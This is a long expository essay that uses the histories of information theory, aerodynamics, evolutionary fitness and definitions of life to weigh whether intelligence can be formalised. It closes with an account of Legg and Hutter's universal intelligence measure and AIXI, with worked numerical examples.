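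Two Bell telephone engineers, Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley, took the first steps toward formalising information. In 1924 Nyquist found that the speed of a telegraph grows with the logarithm of the number of current strengths it uses. In 1928 Hartley proposed measuring information by the logarithm of the number of messages the sender could have chosen. The logarithm matches how people count storage, by which two punched cards hold twice as much as one. If one card can hold any of 1,000 messages, two can hold any of 1,000,000, and the logarithm of 1,000,000 is twice that of 1,000.

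Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, built on both papers. He acknowledged that messages usually have meaning but treated meaning as irrelevant to the engineering problem. The designer of a telephone system doesn't know what people will say on it, so the system has to handle every message they might choose. The message's selection from a set of possible messages, some likelier than others, is what matters to the design.

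Shannon measured the uncertainty of such a selection by its entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th possibility and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. Suppose a source sends four symbols, A, B, C and D, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Its entropy is 1.75 bits. A code that spends two binary digits on every symbol uses 2,000 digits for 1,000 symbols. If A is 0, B is 10, C is 110 and D is 111, the average message of 1,000 symbols takes 1,750 digits, and the receiver can still tell where each symbol ends. No code that lets the receiver recover every message can do better on average.

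Shannon gave an argument for choosing entropy over other conceivable measures of uncertainty. He required that the measure change smoothly with the probabilities, grow with the number of equally likely outcomes, and stay the same when a choice is split into stages. For example, one can choose among three outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 directly, or first toss a fair coin and then, half the time, make a second choice with odds of two to one. The direct choice has an entropy of 1.459 bits. The staged one has 1 bit for the coin toss plus half of 0.918 bits for the second choice, which is also 1.459. Apart from the choice of unit, only Shannon's formula meets all three conditions. But he added that his theory did not need this result. The real justification of the definitions, he wrote, would lie in their implications, which amounts to Carnap's criterion of fruitfulness.

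Shannon noticed that his formula had the same form as entropy in statistical mechanics. He also applied it to English. He generated text by choosing each letter with a probability that depended on the letters before it, and the text looked more like English as he took more preceding letters into account. Choosing whole words, each based on the previous one, produced sequences such as "attack on an English writer that the character of this". He estimated that English is about 50 per cent redundant, counting only patterns that span up to about eight letters. He checked this partly by deleting letters from a passage and seeing whether someone could restore them.

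Language models take the same procedure much further. Their training loss is usually the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next. On average, this loss can never fall below the entropy of the text. Scaling laws for this loss therefore predict a quantity from an established formal theory. That theory was about communication, and Shannon did not offer entropy as a measure of what a writer understands, since a page of random letters has more entropy than a page of an encyclopedia.

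### A limit that took 45 years to approach

The most important result of leaving meaning out was a limit on what any communication system can do. Engineers had reason to think that greater reliability always requires lower speed. If noise flips one binary digit in ten, sending every digit three times and taking a majority vote cuts the error rate from 10 per cent to 2.8 per cent. Sending each digit five times cuts the rate to about 0.9 per cent, but also cuts the useful speed to a fifth. Repetition could eliminate errors entirely only if the speed fell to zero.

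Shannon proved that every noisy channel has a capacity, the rate below which codes can make errors as rare as one likes without any further loss of speed, and above which no code can. For a channel that flips one binary digit in ten, the capacity is 1 minus the entropy of the flip, or about 0.53 useful bits per digit sent. Repeating every digit five times sends only 0.2 useful bits per digit, well under half the capacity, and still leaves errors.

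Telephone signals vary continuously, a case that Shannon took up in the October 1948 instalment of *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. He approached it by dividing the range of possible signals into small regions and letting them shrink. For a channel with a bandwidth of $B$ hertz, and noise of the standard random kind, the capacity in bits per second is

$$C = B \log_2\left(1 + \frac{S}{N}\right)$$

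where $S$ is the power of the signal and $N$ that of the noise. A rough argument shows where the formula comes from. A signal of bandwidth $B$ can take $2B$ independent values per second, and the noise blurs them so that the receiver can distinguish about $\sqrt{1 + S/N}$ levels. Take a telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels, which means that the signal has 1,000 times the power of the noise. The line carries 6,000 values a second, each with about 31.6 distinguishable levels, or 4.98 bits. Its capacity is

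$$3{,}000 \times \log_2(1{,}001) \approx 29{,}900 \text{ bits per second.}$$

Doubling the signal power would add only about 3,000 bits per second, while doubling the bandwidth at the same signal-to-noise ratio would double the capacity. An engineer can calculate the capacity before designing any equipment, much as Carnot's limit applies to an engine whatever its mechanism. For comparison, a commercial telephone modem from 1962 sent 300 bits per second, and the 1994 standard allowed 28,800.

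At first, the limit was little help in building anything. Shannon proved that codes chosen at random are good on average, so good codes must exist, but his proof does not provide a practical one. A receiver using a random code with 500 useful bits in each block would have to compare each received block with $2^{500}$ possible messages. The problem was to find codes that were random enough to work well but had enough structure to be decoded in practice.

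*Channel Coding* (Costello and Forney, 2006) traces the search from the first error-correcting codes onwards. For a long time, much of the effort went into algebraic codes, which are mathematically elegant but did not turn out to be the way to reach the limit. Robert Gallager proposed a better kind in his 1960 doctoral thesis at MIT. In his codes, each check covers only a few digits, and the decoder repeatedly passes estimates of each digit's reliability between checks. Estimates that circulate in a closed loop can reinforce themselves, like a rumour that people believe because they keep hearing it from the same few friends, so Gallager designed the codes to make such loops rare (MIT News). According to TV Technology's *Reviewing Next-Generation Error Correction Codes*, nobody put Gallager's codes to practical use until after the mid-1990s.

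In 1993 the French engineers Claude Berrou and Alain Glavieux, with a third author, Punya Thitimajshima, presented their "turbo codes". Many experts in the audience did not believe the results. TU Berlin's *References & Further Reading* puts the codes within 0.5 decibels of Shannon's limit, and *Coding Theory Series* gives 0.7. The codes therefore needed roughly 12 to 17 per cent more power than the theoretical minimum. Newswise's *Closing in on the Perfect Code* exaggerates slightly in describing this as reaching the limit. Gallager's codes have since come closer. It took until 2009 for Erdal Arıkan to publish codes with both a practical decoding method and a proof that they reach capacity for an important class of channels.

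For those 45 years, engineers mainly learned from the theory how much room for improvement was left. A team several decibels short of the limit knew that better codes existed, and that it could stop once the gap was down to half a decibel. AI researchers have no comparable limit for intelligence. Judging by the history of coding, finding one might not show them how to build a better system.

### What the Wright brothers knew about wings

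Birds use their wings for both lift and propulsion, and many early inventors tried to copy them. Around 1800, George Cayley, a Yorkshire landowner, separated the two jobs. A fixed surface would provide the lift, and some other device would push the machine through the air. This removed flapping from the problem and left a question about forces, namely how much weight a surface of a given size and shape can support at a given speed.

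The Wrights answered it with an empirical formula that experimenters had been using for some time:

$$L = k \, S \, V^2 \, C_L$$

Here $L$ is the lift in pounds, $S$ the wing area in square feet and $V$ the speed in miles per hour. The lift coefficient $C_L$ depends on the shape of the wing and its angle to the wind. The constant $k$ is the same for all wings, and its usual value, 0.005, came from John Smeaton. The Wrights took $C_L$ from a table by the German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal.

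The Wright brothers' 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. That autumn they built a wind tunnel, a six-foot wooden box with a fan at one end. They hung small metal wings in it on balances made from hacksaw blades and bicycle-spoke wire, and tested dozens of shapes at a range of angles. They found that Lilienthal's table was fairly accurate for the kind of wing he had tested, that long narrow wings did better than short broad ones, and that the constant $k$ was nearer 0.0033. Their 1903 aeroplane had roughly 510 square feet of wing and weighed about 750 pounds with its pilot. At 30 miles an hour and a lift coefficient of 0.5, the old value of $k$ gives a lift of about 1,150 pounds for a wing of that size, and the new value gives about 760.

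The brothers also used their tables to design propellers, which they treated as rotating wings. On 17 December 1903 they made four flights, the first lasting 12 seconds and the last 59. They achieved this with careful measurement and a formula whose constants came from experiment, but without an explanation of why a wing produces lift. Scaling laws in AI are similar in that they can be very useful for planning within the tested range but do not explain their own constants.

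### The circulation theory of lift

Mathematicians had a detailed theory of fluids by then, but it seemed useless for flight. In a frictionless fluid, the simplest solution for the flow around a wing gives no lift and no drag. An older formula, derived from Newton's picture of air as separate particles striking the surface, gave far too little lift at small angles.

The way out was to add circulation. Imagine a closed loop around the wing and add up the speed of the air along it. If air moves faster over the top than underneath, the total, written $\Gamma$, is not zero. For a wing so long that its ends don't matter, the lift on each metre of span is

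$$L = \rho V \Gamma$$

where $\rho$ is the density of the air and $V$ its speed relative to the wing. The English car engineer Frederick Lanchester had developed the idea in the 1890s, but he struggled to get it accepted and published it in full only in 1907. Wilhelm Kutta, in Munich, calculated the lift of a curved plate in 1902, with Lilienthal's gliders in mind. Nikolai Joukowski, in Moscow, proved the general formula in 1906.

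The equations of an ideal fluid allow infinitely many values for the $\Gamma$ in this formula. Kutta and Joukowski chose the one for which air leaves the sharp rear edge of the wing smoothly, as it does on real wings at small angles. For a thin flat wing measuring $c$ from front to back, at an angle $\alpha$ to the wind, this gives $\Gamma = \pi c V \sin\alpha$. A wing measuring two metres from front to back, at five degrees to a wind of 14 metres per second, has a lift of about 129 newtons per metre of span, enough to hold up 13 kilograms. The formula based on Newton's picture gives less than 4 newtons for the same wing.

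So a theory of lift already existed in part when the Wrights flew, but it covered only idealised wings of infinite length, and they worked without it. Ludwig Prandtl, in Göttingen, made it useful to designers. In 1904 he explained how a theory without friction could be nearly right: at small angles, friction matters mainly in a thin layer next to the surface. By about 1918 he had extended the theory to wings with ends. Air slips around the tips from below to above and leaves swirling trails behind, which tilt the lift slightly backwards and so create drag. For the best possible distribution of lift along the wing, the coefficient of this drag is

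$$C_D = \frac{C_L^2}{\pi A}$$

where $A$ is the ratio of the wing's span to its depth. At a lift coefficient of 0.5, raising the ratio from 3 to 6 halves the coefficient from 0.027 to 0.013. The Wrights had discovered the advantage of long wings in their tunnel, and designers could now calculate it for a wing that nobody had built.

German designers began to use the Göttingen theory during the First World War. In Britain, many specialists distrusted it because it ignored friction, and it became standard there and in the United States only in the 1920s. It therefore began to guide design ten to twenty years after the first flight. It did not cover the control of an aeroplane, which the Wrights had regarded as the hardest part of flight. Because it left out most of the effects of friction, it also could not predict the angle at which a wing stalls, so designers kept using wind tunnels to find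 it.

Goertzel (2021) writes in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* that nobody has a theory of general intelligence that can guide AI design as precisely as aerodynamic theory guides aircraft design. He also points out that theory has come both before and after practical success in AI. Useful theory about genetic algorithms, which improve programs or designs by imitating natural selection, came well after the experiments. Some useful theory about neural networks came early, but results were unimpressive for decades until the hardware improved. Aerodynamics is a high standard, which aviation did not meet until many types of aeroplane were already in service. It may also be the wrong standard, because aerodynamics became precise by dealing with forces on a surface, and nobody has yet shown which quantity should replace lift in a theory of intelligence.

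## Fitness and life, concepts with no single agreed formula

Heat, computation, information and lift eventually got exact definitions that most specialists accept. Biologists have no such definition of fitness or life, although they understand a great deal about living things and have exact mathematics for parts of evolution. Richard Ngo compares intelligence to fitness for this reason.

### Counting offspring and predicting them

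Charles Darwin's theory of natural selection starts from the fact that organisms differ in ways that affect how many offspring they leave. If the offspring inherit these differences, the helpful ones spread. Biologists say that the more successful organisms have greater fitness. Counting offspring is the obvious way to measure fitness, but it makes "fitter organisms leave more offspring" true by definition, so that statement can't explain why anything evolved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* says that biologists have often invited this objection by defining fitness as reproductive success.

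Counting offspring also makes no allowance for luck. The philosopher Michael Scriven imagined identical twins who leave different numbers of offspring. If one died young in an accident, most people would hesitate to call that twin less fit. Sober (2019), in *Fitness and the Twins*, replies that the theory doesn't need to settle the matter, because it concerns the fitness of traits, not individuals. But luck affects traits too. Suppose a census finds that type A leaves seven offspring for every three of type B, and a generation later the two types leave equal numbers. A may be fitter and have had a bad year, or the first result may have been a fluke. Older censuses could have been flukes too. A biologist who knew that A's colouring hides it from hawks would have evidence of A's fitness that doesn't come from counting.

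This suggests defining fitness by how well an organism's traits solve the problems its environment poses, which the encyclopedia calls ecological fitness. Ecological fitness would explain reproductive success, but nobody can list all the problems or say how to weigh good camouflage against a poor sense of smell. *The Two Faces of Fitness* (Sober 2001) describes the concept's two roles as "ecological descriptor" and "mathematical predictor". In Sober's account, biologists widened the first to match the second. Fitness once meant vigour, which a peacock's tail does not improve. It came to include fertility, so that an organism's fitness was its chance of reaching adulthood multiplied by the number of offspring an adult could expect. Under this definition, a trait that guarantees survival but causes sterility has a fitness of zero.

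### The propensity interpretation

In the late 1970s the philosophers Robert Brandon, Susan Mills and John Beatty proposed that fitness is a propensity, a tendency that may or may not show itself. An organism can be fit without reproducing, just as a glass can be fragile without ever being dropped. This removes the circularity, because the tendency explains the number of offspring and chance accounts for any mismatch between the two.

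To make the tendency exact, they used the expected number of offspring,

$$\sum_i i \, p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of having exactly $i$ offspring. In one of Sober's examples, an organism has probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125 of having 0, 1, 2 and 3 offspring, which gives an expected number of 0.875.

Types with the same expected number of offspring can have different prospects. For example, a population might have two A's and two B's, which reproduce without mating and then die. Each A always has two offspring. The B's all have one in a bad year and three in a good year, and the two kinds of year are equally likely. Both types average two offspring. But the next generation has four A's and either two or six B's, so A's share will be 4/6 or 4/10, which averages 0.533. If good and bad years alternate, after ten generations one A has 1,024 descendants and one B has 243.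 The geometric mean, which is 2 for A and about 1.73 for B, is the better predictor here.

Another complication arises if each individual's luck is separate. Sober imagines four cows in the corners of a large pasture. Two always have two calves, while each of the other two tosses her own coin and has either one or three. The steady type's expected share rises again, to about 0.52. With a hundred steady cows, the coin-tossers' disadvantage almost disappears. The biologist John Gillespie found that in such cases fitness is roughly the mean number of offspring minus the variance divided by the population size. So a cow's fitness depends on how many other cows there are, even if they never affect her. Sober concludes that fitness in this sense can't be a propensity of the organism.

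One generation may also be too short a period to measure fitness. A mother with five sons and five daughters has as many children as a mother with ten daughters, but if males are scarce, the first mother will probably have more grandchildren. And it isn't always clear what to count. Fungus and termites can live together in colonies, and the spread of one species' genes doesn't track how such a colony evolves.

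Brandon responded by defining fitness as the expected number of offspring minus some function of the variance and the environment. A biologist can write down this function only after studying the case. The encyclopedia's objection is that no list of what the function might include can be complete, because every reproductive strategy can provoke a counter-strategy. On this view, biologists have only a collection of ways to measure fitness, and the article concludes that the problem of defining it remains. Abrams (2009) disagrees, arguing that comparisons of fitness can have a single mathematical form, provided one first specifies which evolutionary effect they concern. Sober compares the corrections to Einstein's revision of mass, which seemed strange but improved predictions. These replies make it plausible that fitness can be defined exactly relative to a purpose, but they still take the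 probabilities of leaving offspring as given, and the organism's traits don't appear in the formula.

### The Price equation

George Price was an engineer at IBM who took up evolutionary genetics at 44. In *Selection and Covariance* (Price, 1970), he announced a new mathematical treatment of selection in general. The full equation applies to any population and involves very little algebra.

Suppose that type $i$ makes up a share $q_i$ of the population, has the value $z_i$ for some trait, and leaves $w_i$ offspring per head. If $\bar w$ is the average number of offspring, a share $q_i w_i/\bar w$ of the next generation descends from type $i$. These descendants may differ from their parents by an amount $\Delta z_i$. The new average of the trait is therefore

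$$\sum_i q_i \frac{w_i}{\bar w}(z_i + \Delta z_i).$$

Subtracting the old average and multiplying by $\bar w$ gives the Price equation:

$$\bar w \, \Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathrm{E}(w \, \Delta z)$$

The first term on the right represents selection. It is the covariance of offspring number and trait, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, and it is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. The second term covers all changes in the trait between parent and offspring, such as those caused by mutation.

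Take two equally common types, one leaving 3 offspring and the other 1. Let $z$ be 1 for the first type and 0 for the second, so that the average of $z$ is the first type's share. The average number of offspring is 2. The covariance is (3 × 1 + 1 × 0)/2 − 2 × 0.5, which is 0.5. If offspring are like their parents, the second term is zero, and

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{0.5}{2} = 0.25.$$

The first type's share rises from 0.5 to 0.75, which is correct because that type produced three of every four offspring. If one in ten of its offspring mutates into the second type, the second term becomes 0.5 × 3 × (−0.1), or −0.15, and the share rises only to 0.675.

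Price thought the equation could apply far beyond genetics. His essay *The Nature of Selection* (Price, 1995), written around 1971 and published after his death, treats trial-and-error learning, crystal growth and choosing a book from a shelf as selection. He called selection theory "a theory waiting to be born" and compared it to communication theory before Shannon. Just as Hartley had needed a definition of information that left out meaning, Price hoped to supply a definition of selection that left out preference and decision. *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* lists later proposals to use similar equations for cultural change, learning from reward and changes in the brain, but notes that their scope depends on the structural assumptions behind the equation.

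### What the equation can and cannot predict

The numbers 3 and 1 in the example came from counting offspring, and the equation can't derive them from the animals' traits. It also can't predict the generation after next. If the types kept leaving 3 and 1 offspring, the first type's share would next reach 0.9, but the equation doesn't ensure that they will. Frank (1995), in *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics*, explains that forecasting further ahead requires extra assumptions about the particular case. He calls the equation a mathematical tautology, meaning that it is true whatever happens.

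Critics have since used the same word as a complaint. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, quotes some of them, including Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues, who compare the equation to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice to always score one more goal than the opponent. Frank answers that much of mathematics is rewriting the same thing in another form, which is worthwhile if it reveals something the old form hid.

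The study of altruism supports him. The biologist William Hamilton had shown that helping another animal can evolve when

$$rb - c > 0$$

where $c$ is the cost to the helper, $b$ the benefit to the recipient and $r$ their relatedness. Hamilton first understood $r$ as a matter of shared ancestors. In 1970 he derived the rule again from Price's equation, and $r$ turned out to be a statistical association between the genes of the two animals, whatever its cause. It can therefore be negative, if the recipient is less like the helper than an average member of the population is. With $r$ at −0.25, an act that costs its author one offspring and its victim six gives (−0.25) × (−6) − 1, or 0.5, so natural selection can favour spite. Frank's earlier article mentions a possible case in flour beetles, in which a gene in the mother kills any offspring that lack it.

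The Price equation is therefore fruitful in something like Carnap's sense, since it led to a result that biologists had missed. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, also values it more as a general theory of selection than as a way to predict evolution. Someone may find a similarly exact identity that relates an agent's success to its abilities. It could hold for every agent without helping anyone predict which agent will do well.

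### Laws for particular kinds of case

Biologists have no general formula for calculating fitness from traits. Thick fur helps a fox in the Arctic but is a burden in the desert, and a bacterium has no fur. According to *Fitness and Explanation*, different kinds of organisms have different properties, so different features of the environment matter to their survival. Two equally fit organisms may share no physical property that makes them fit.

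In *What Darwin Got Wrong*, Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini conclude from this dependence on context that there are probably no laws of selection. In *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, Sober (2010) replies that the gravitational force on the Earth also depends on the positions of countless other bodies, yet physicists still have a law of gravity. He points to the many models that each cover one kind of case, such as how animals should search for food or how many sons they should have.

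Ronald Fisher's 1930 model of the sex ratio is one of these. Suppose a population has 200 males and 100 females, who produce 600 young. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so the males average three each and the females six. A parent who produces daughters can expect twice as many grandchildren per child as a parent who produces sons. Any inherited tendency to have daughters will spread until females are no longer scarce. The argument assumes random mating and that sons and daughters take equal resources to raise. If a population meets these conditions, the model predicts the direction of selection without any information about the species' other physical traits.

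Sober's comparison with gravity works as a defence of laws, but it doesn't supply a formula for fitness. Physicists know in advance that gravity depends on mass and distance, whereas biologists have to find out what matters for each species, which they can often do. Weber (1996), in *Fitness Made Physical*, argues that fitness depends causally on an organism's physical properties and so can be explained from them. Such explanations may be very good and still apply only to the organisms and conditions studied. A theory of intelligence might likewise give exact results only for certain kinds of learner in certain kinds of environment.

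### Life without a definition

Scientists worked out much of how living things function without agreeing on what life is. In the nineteenth century many doubted that chemistry alone could account for living things. Louis Pasteur tied fermentation to living yeast cells, but in 1897 Eduard Buchner fermented sugar with yeast juice that contained no living cells. Hans Krebs worked out a central cycle of reactions in metabolism in 1937. Gregor Mendel had found regular ratios in the inheritance of peas by 1866, and between 1944 and the mid-1960s biologists identified DNA as the genetic material, found its structure and worked out how it specifies proteins.

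Scientists have proposed many definitions of life. In 1944 the physicist Erwin Schrödinger wrote that an organism keeps itself in order by drawing "negative entropy" from its surroundings, but a refrigerator similarly keeps its inside cold by releasing heat into the room. In the 1970s Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described a living thing as a network of processes that continually produces its own parts and boundary. This fits cells well but doesn't require reproduction. A definition associated with NASA requires a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution, but a mule can't reproduce, and even a fertile rabbit doesn't evolve by itself. In 2011 Edward Trifonov compared the wording of 123 definitions and reduced them to self-reproduction with variations, which seems to include some computer viruses.

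Carol Cleland and Christopher Chyba argued in 2002 that attempts to define life are premature. Before chemists had a theory of molecules, people could describe water as a clear liquid that quenches thirst, but they could not have discovered that it is H₂O by thinking about the word. Biologists face an added difficulty because all known life descends from common ancestors and may share features that life elsewhere lacks. Edouard Machery went further in 2012, arguing that researchers in different fields need different concepts of life and have no reason to settle on one.

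*Why You Can't Say AI Is—or Is Not—Intelligent*, an essay by a cognitive scientist, applies the same reasoning to AI. It recommends theories of how agents handle goals, memory and attention, and expects a useful definition of intelligence to come out of them. The history of biochemistry supports starting there. But the lack of an agreed definition of life has made it harder to judge cases unlike any that biologists knew. In 1976 the Viking landers tested Martian soil, and one experiment gave the response its designers had expected from microbes, while another instrument found no convincing sign of organic molecules. Most scientists attributed the response to unusual chemistry, though a few disputed this for decades. For similar reasons, it may be hard to settle whether a novel machine is intelligent.

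### The cases side by side

The table compares fitness and life with the earlier cases. "Left out" means what people had to ignore to get an exact theory.

| Case | Practice | Theory | Measured first | Idealised | Left out | What the theory could predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat engines | Steam pumps from 1698 | 1824–1850s | Work per bushel of coal, temperature, heat | An engine that can run in reverse | Boilers, valves, the nature of heat | The most work that heat can yield between two temperatures |
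| Computation | Calculation by rote, for centuries | 1936 | Nothing | A clerk with unlimited time and paper | Insight, speed | Which problems no method can solve |
| Information | Telegraphs, for about a century | 1948 | Signalling speed | Very long messages with known probabilities | Meaning | The highest reliable rate over a noisy channel |
| Flight | Gliders in the 1890s, powered flight in 1903 | 1902–1918 | Lift and drag | Air without friction | Stalling, control | Lift at small angles, drag of an untested wing |
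| Fitness | Breeding, for millennia | 1930 (sex ratio), 1970 (Price equation) | Offspring, inherited traits | Random mating, equal costs | How traits produce offspring | The direction of selection under stated conditions |
| Life | Brewing, farming, medicine | None for life as a whole | Chemical reactions, ratios in inheritance | Separate reactions and genes | What all life has in common | Products of reactions, a protein's sequence from its gene |

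The comparison makes it doubtful that good measurement is enough to produce a formal theory. Biologists can count offspring about as precisely as Smeaton could weigh coal, but this hasn't given them a formula for fitness. Turing formalized computation without needing any measurements. Carnot succeeded because the limit on an engine's work doesn't depend on its mechanism, but the mechanism is most of what people want to know about fitness.

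### Technologies that still lack a theory

The first four cases in the table are famous because a theory followed, so we can infer little from them about how often one does. A writer looking for an encouraging example would find the steam engine whether ten or ninety out of a hundred technologies eventually got an exact theory. Fitness and life don't correct this bias, since people choose them as examples because they lack a single agreed formula.

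A fairer sample would include general anaesthesia. Surgeons have used it since 1846, and around 1900 Hans Meyer and Charles Overton independently found that an anaesthetic's strength closely follows how well it dissolves in olive oil. Halothane dissolves about 160 times as well as nitrous oxide and works at about 1/140 of the concentration. For decades this rule suggested that anaesthetics act on the fatty membranes of nerve cells. Then researchers found oily compounds that should anaesthetise animals according to the rule but don't, and in 1984 Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed that anaesthetics also act on a protein with no fat present. Researchers have since identified many proteins that these drugs affect, but they still don't agree on how the drugs cause unconsciousness. The oil rule held over a wide range but suggested the wrong mechanism, which is a reason to be cautious about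 inferring a theory from a scaling law.

Superconductors, which carry current without resistance, show how much the wait for a theory can vary within one field. Physicists discovered the first superconductor in 1911 and had a successful theory of it and similar materials by 1957. In 1986 they found a family that works at much higher temperatures. Manufacturers now make wire from these newer materials, but physicists still disagree about why they superconduct.

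Even a complete list of technologies would leave a problem, because a technology that lacks a theory may soon get one. By 1823, the steam engine had existed for 125 years without a general theory, and Carnot published one in 1824.

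## Mathematical definitions of intelligence and their limits

Exact definitions of intelligence already exist, and the best known is older than today's language models. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) summarized what psychologists and AI researchers had written about intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then turned this phrase into a formula. Nobody can calculate the formula's exact value for a real system, and which of two agents scores higher can depend on a choice that the formula leaves open.

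### Universal intelligence, term by term

In Legg and Hutter's setting, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which succeeds in half the rounds. If the coins are biased, a good player notices after a while and changes the guess. Reward takes the place of a goal, so the same setting can describe chess, driving or any other task that someone can score.

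The success of an agent $\pi$ in an environment $\mu$ is the total reward it can expect there, written $V(\pi, \mu)$. This total depends on how many rounds are counted. One agent might earn 0.9 per round from the start, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per round. The first is ahead after 100 rounds and the second after 1,000. Researchers usually discount later rewards at a fixed rate, but they have to choose that rate. Legg and Hutter instead allowed only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so that each environment has its own built-in trade-off between early and late rewards.

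Legg and Hutter included every such environment that a computer program could simulate, given enough time. There are infinitely many, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simple ones, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on it too. People who see 2, 4, 6, 8 should continue with 10, although the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also gives those four numbers for $k = 1$ to $4$ and continues with 58.

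To measure simplicity they used Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object on a chosen reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A trillion random digits almost certainly have a high one. An environment's weight is $2^{-K}$, so each extra bit of complexity halves it. An agent's universal intelligence is the weighted sum

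$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V(\pi, \mu).$$

Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score very low on Legg and Hutter's measure, because chess is a single environment with a small weight. They argue that a far simpler program would score higher. This program keeps a table of which action has led to the best rewards after each observation, and almost every environment has some regularity that such a table can exploit.

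Legg and Hutter's score doesn't depend on how an agent works. They accept that a huge table of precomputed answers would count as highly intelligent if it earned high rewards. They consider limits on time and memory either unnecessary or wrong in a definition of intelligence. They point out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just for having a smaller brain. Vastola and Wang, by contrast, make limited resources central to their definitions.

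### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Hutter had already described the agent that maximises this score, which he calls AIXI. It builds on a method of prediction by Ray Solomonoff, who weighed every program that could have produced the data so far and gave shorter programs more weight. AIXI does the same with environments. It keeps all those that fit its history, works out what each would do in response to every possible course of action, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. If $a$ stands for an action, $e$ for what the environment sends back (including the reward $r$) and $m$ for the last turn, the choice at turn $k$ is

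$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \left(r_k + \cdots + r_m\right) \xi(e_{1:m} \,\|\, a_{1:m})$$

where $\xi$ is the probability of those responses in the weighted mixture of all environments. The alternating sums and maxima mean that AIXI averages over what the environment might do and assumes that it will itself choose well later. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, claimed strong arguments that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible".

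No computer can run AIXI or calculate $\Upsilon$, because no program can calculate $K$ for every object. To be sure that a string's complexity is 500 bits, one would have to check that no shorter program prints it. Some shorter programs run for a very long time, and Turing showed that no general method can distinguish these from programs that never finish. One can lower the estimate by finding shorter programs, but in general one can't know whether an even shorter one exists. Even if the values of $K$ were known, looking ahead over every possible future would take too much computation to be practical.

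Hutter also designed a computable version, AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs up to $l$ bits long and runs each for at most time $t$. In a precise sense it does better than any other agent within the same limits, but its computing time is on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$. For programs of 100 bits, about the length of a dozen characters of text, and a thousandth of a second each, that is roughly $10^{27}$ seconds, or about three billion times the age of the universe.

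Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity, which nobody can fully check, but statisticians still test sequences for many particular regularities. Defining randomness by one set of tests would be worse, because someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. This is a reasonable defence of uncomputable definitions. But AIXI's maximum score has no formula like the one for Carnot's ideal engine, which nobody can build either but whose maximum efficiency can be calculated from two temperatures.

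One can estimate $\Upsilon$ by testing an agent in a sample of randomly generated environments and weighting the results by program length. Legg and Veness took up this problem in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). One can also replace $K$ with a measure that is computable because it also counts a program's running time. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test did this for letter sequences. The sequence a, d, g, j, which continues with m, has a complexity of 9 on his scale, while a, a, z, c, y, e, x, which continues with g, has a complexity of 12. In 2007 Legg and Hutter knew of no other formal definition that had produced a usable test.

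### Two agents and two environments

A small example shows how much the score depends on the weights. Suppose an agent has two buttons. An environment called Repeat rewards it for pressing the same button as last time, and one called Alternate rewards it for pressing the other button. The second press can earn 1/2, the third 1/4, the fourth 1/8 and so on, so the total reward is at most 1.

The agent Stay begins by repeating, and the agent Switch begins by alternating. Each changes permanently to the other pattern if its first choice earns nothing. Stay therefore earns 1 in Repeat and 1/2 in Alternate, while Switch earns 1/2 in Repeat and 1 in Alternate. If Repeat has a complexity of 3 bits and Alternate 5 bits, their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, and Stay's score is 1/8 + 1/64, or about 0.141. The last column of the table swaps the complexities.

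| Agent | Reward in Repeat | Reward in Alternate | Score if Repeat is simpler | Score if Alternate is simpler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1 | 1/2 | 0.141 | 0.094 |
| Switch | 1/2 | 1 | 0.094 | 0.141 |

The two agents learn equally fast and differ only in their first guess, so their ranking depends entirely on which environment is simpler, and that depends on the reference machine. Repeat may have the shorter program if the machine's language has a built-in instruction for "same as before", while Alternate may have the shorter one if the built-in instruction is for "the opposite of before".

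A third agent, Stubborn, repeats forever. It earns 1 in Repeat and 0 in Alternate. Stay does at least as well in both environments, so no choice of weights can rank Stubborn above Stay.

### What Leike and Hutter proved

In many uses of Kolmogorov complexity, the choice of machine hardly matters. A program for one machine will run on another with a translator added, so switching machines changes every complexity by at most the translator's length. If a string has a complexity of a million bits, a thousand-bit translator makes little difference. When Solomonoff's method predicts a sequence that follows a fixed rule, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity, so switching machines adds only a limited number of errors.

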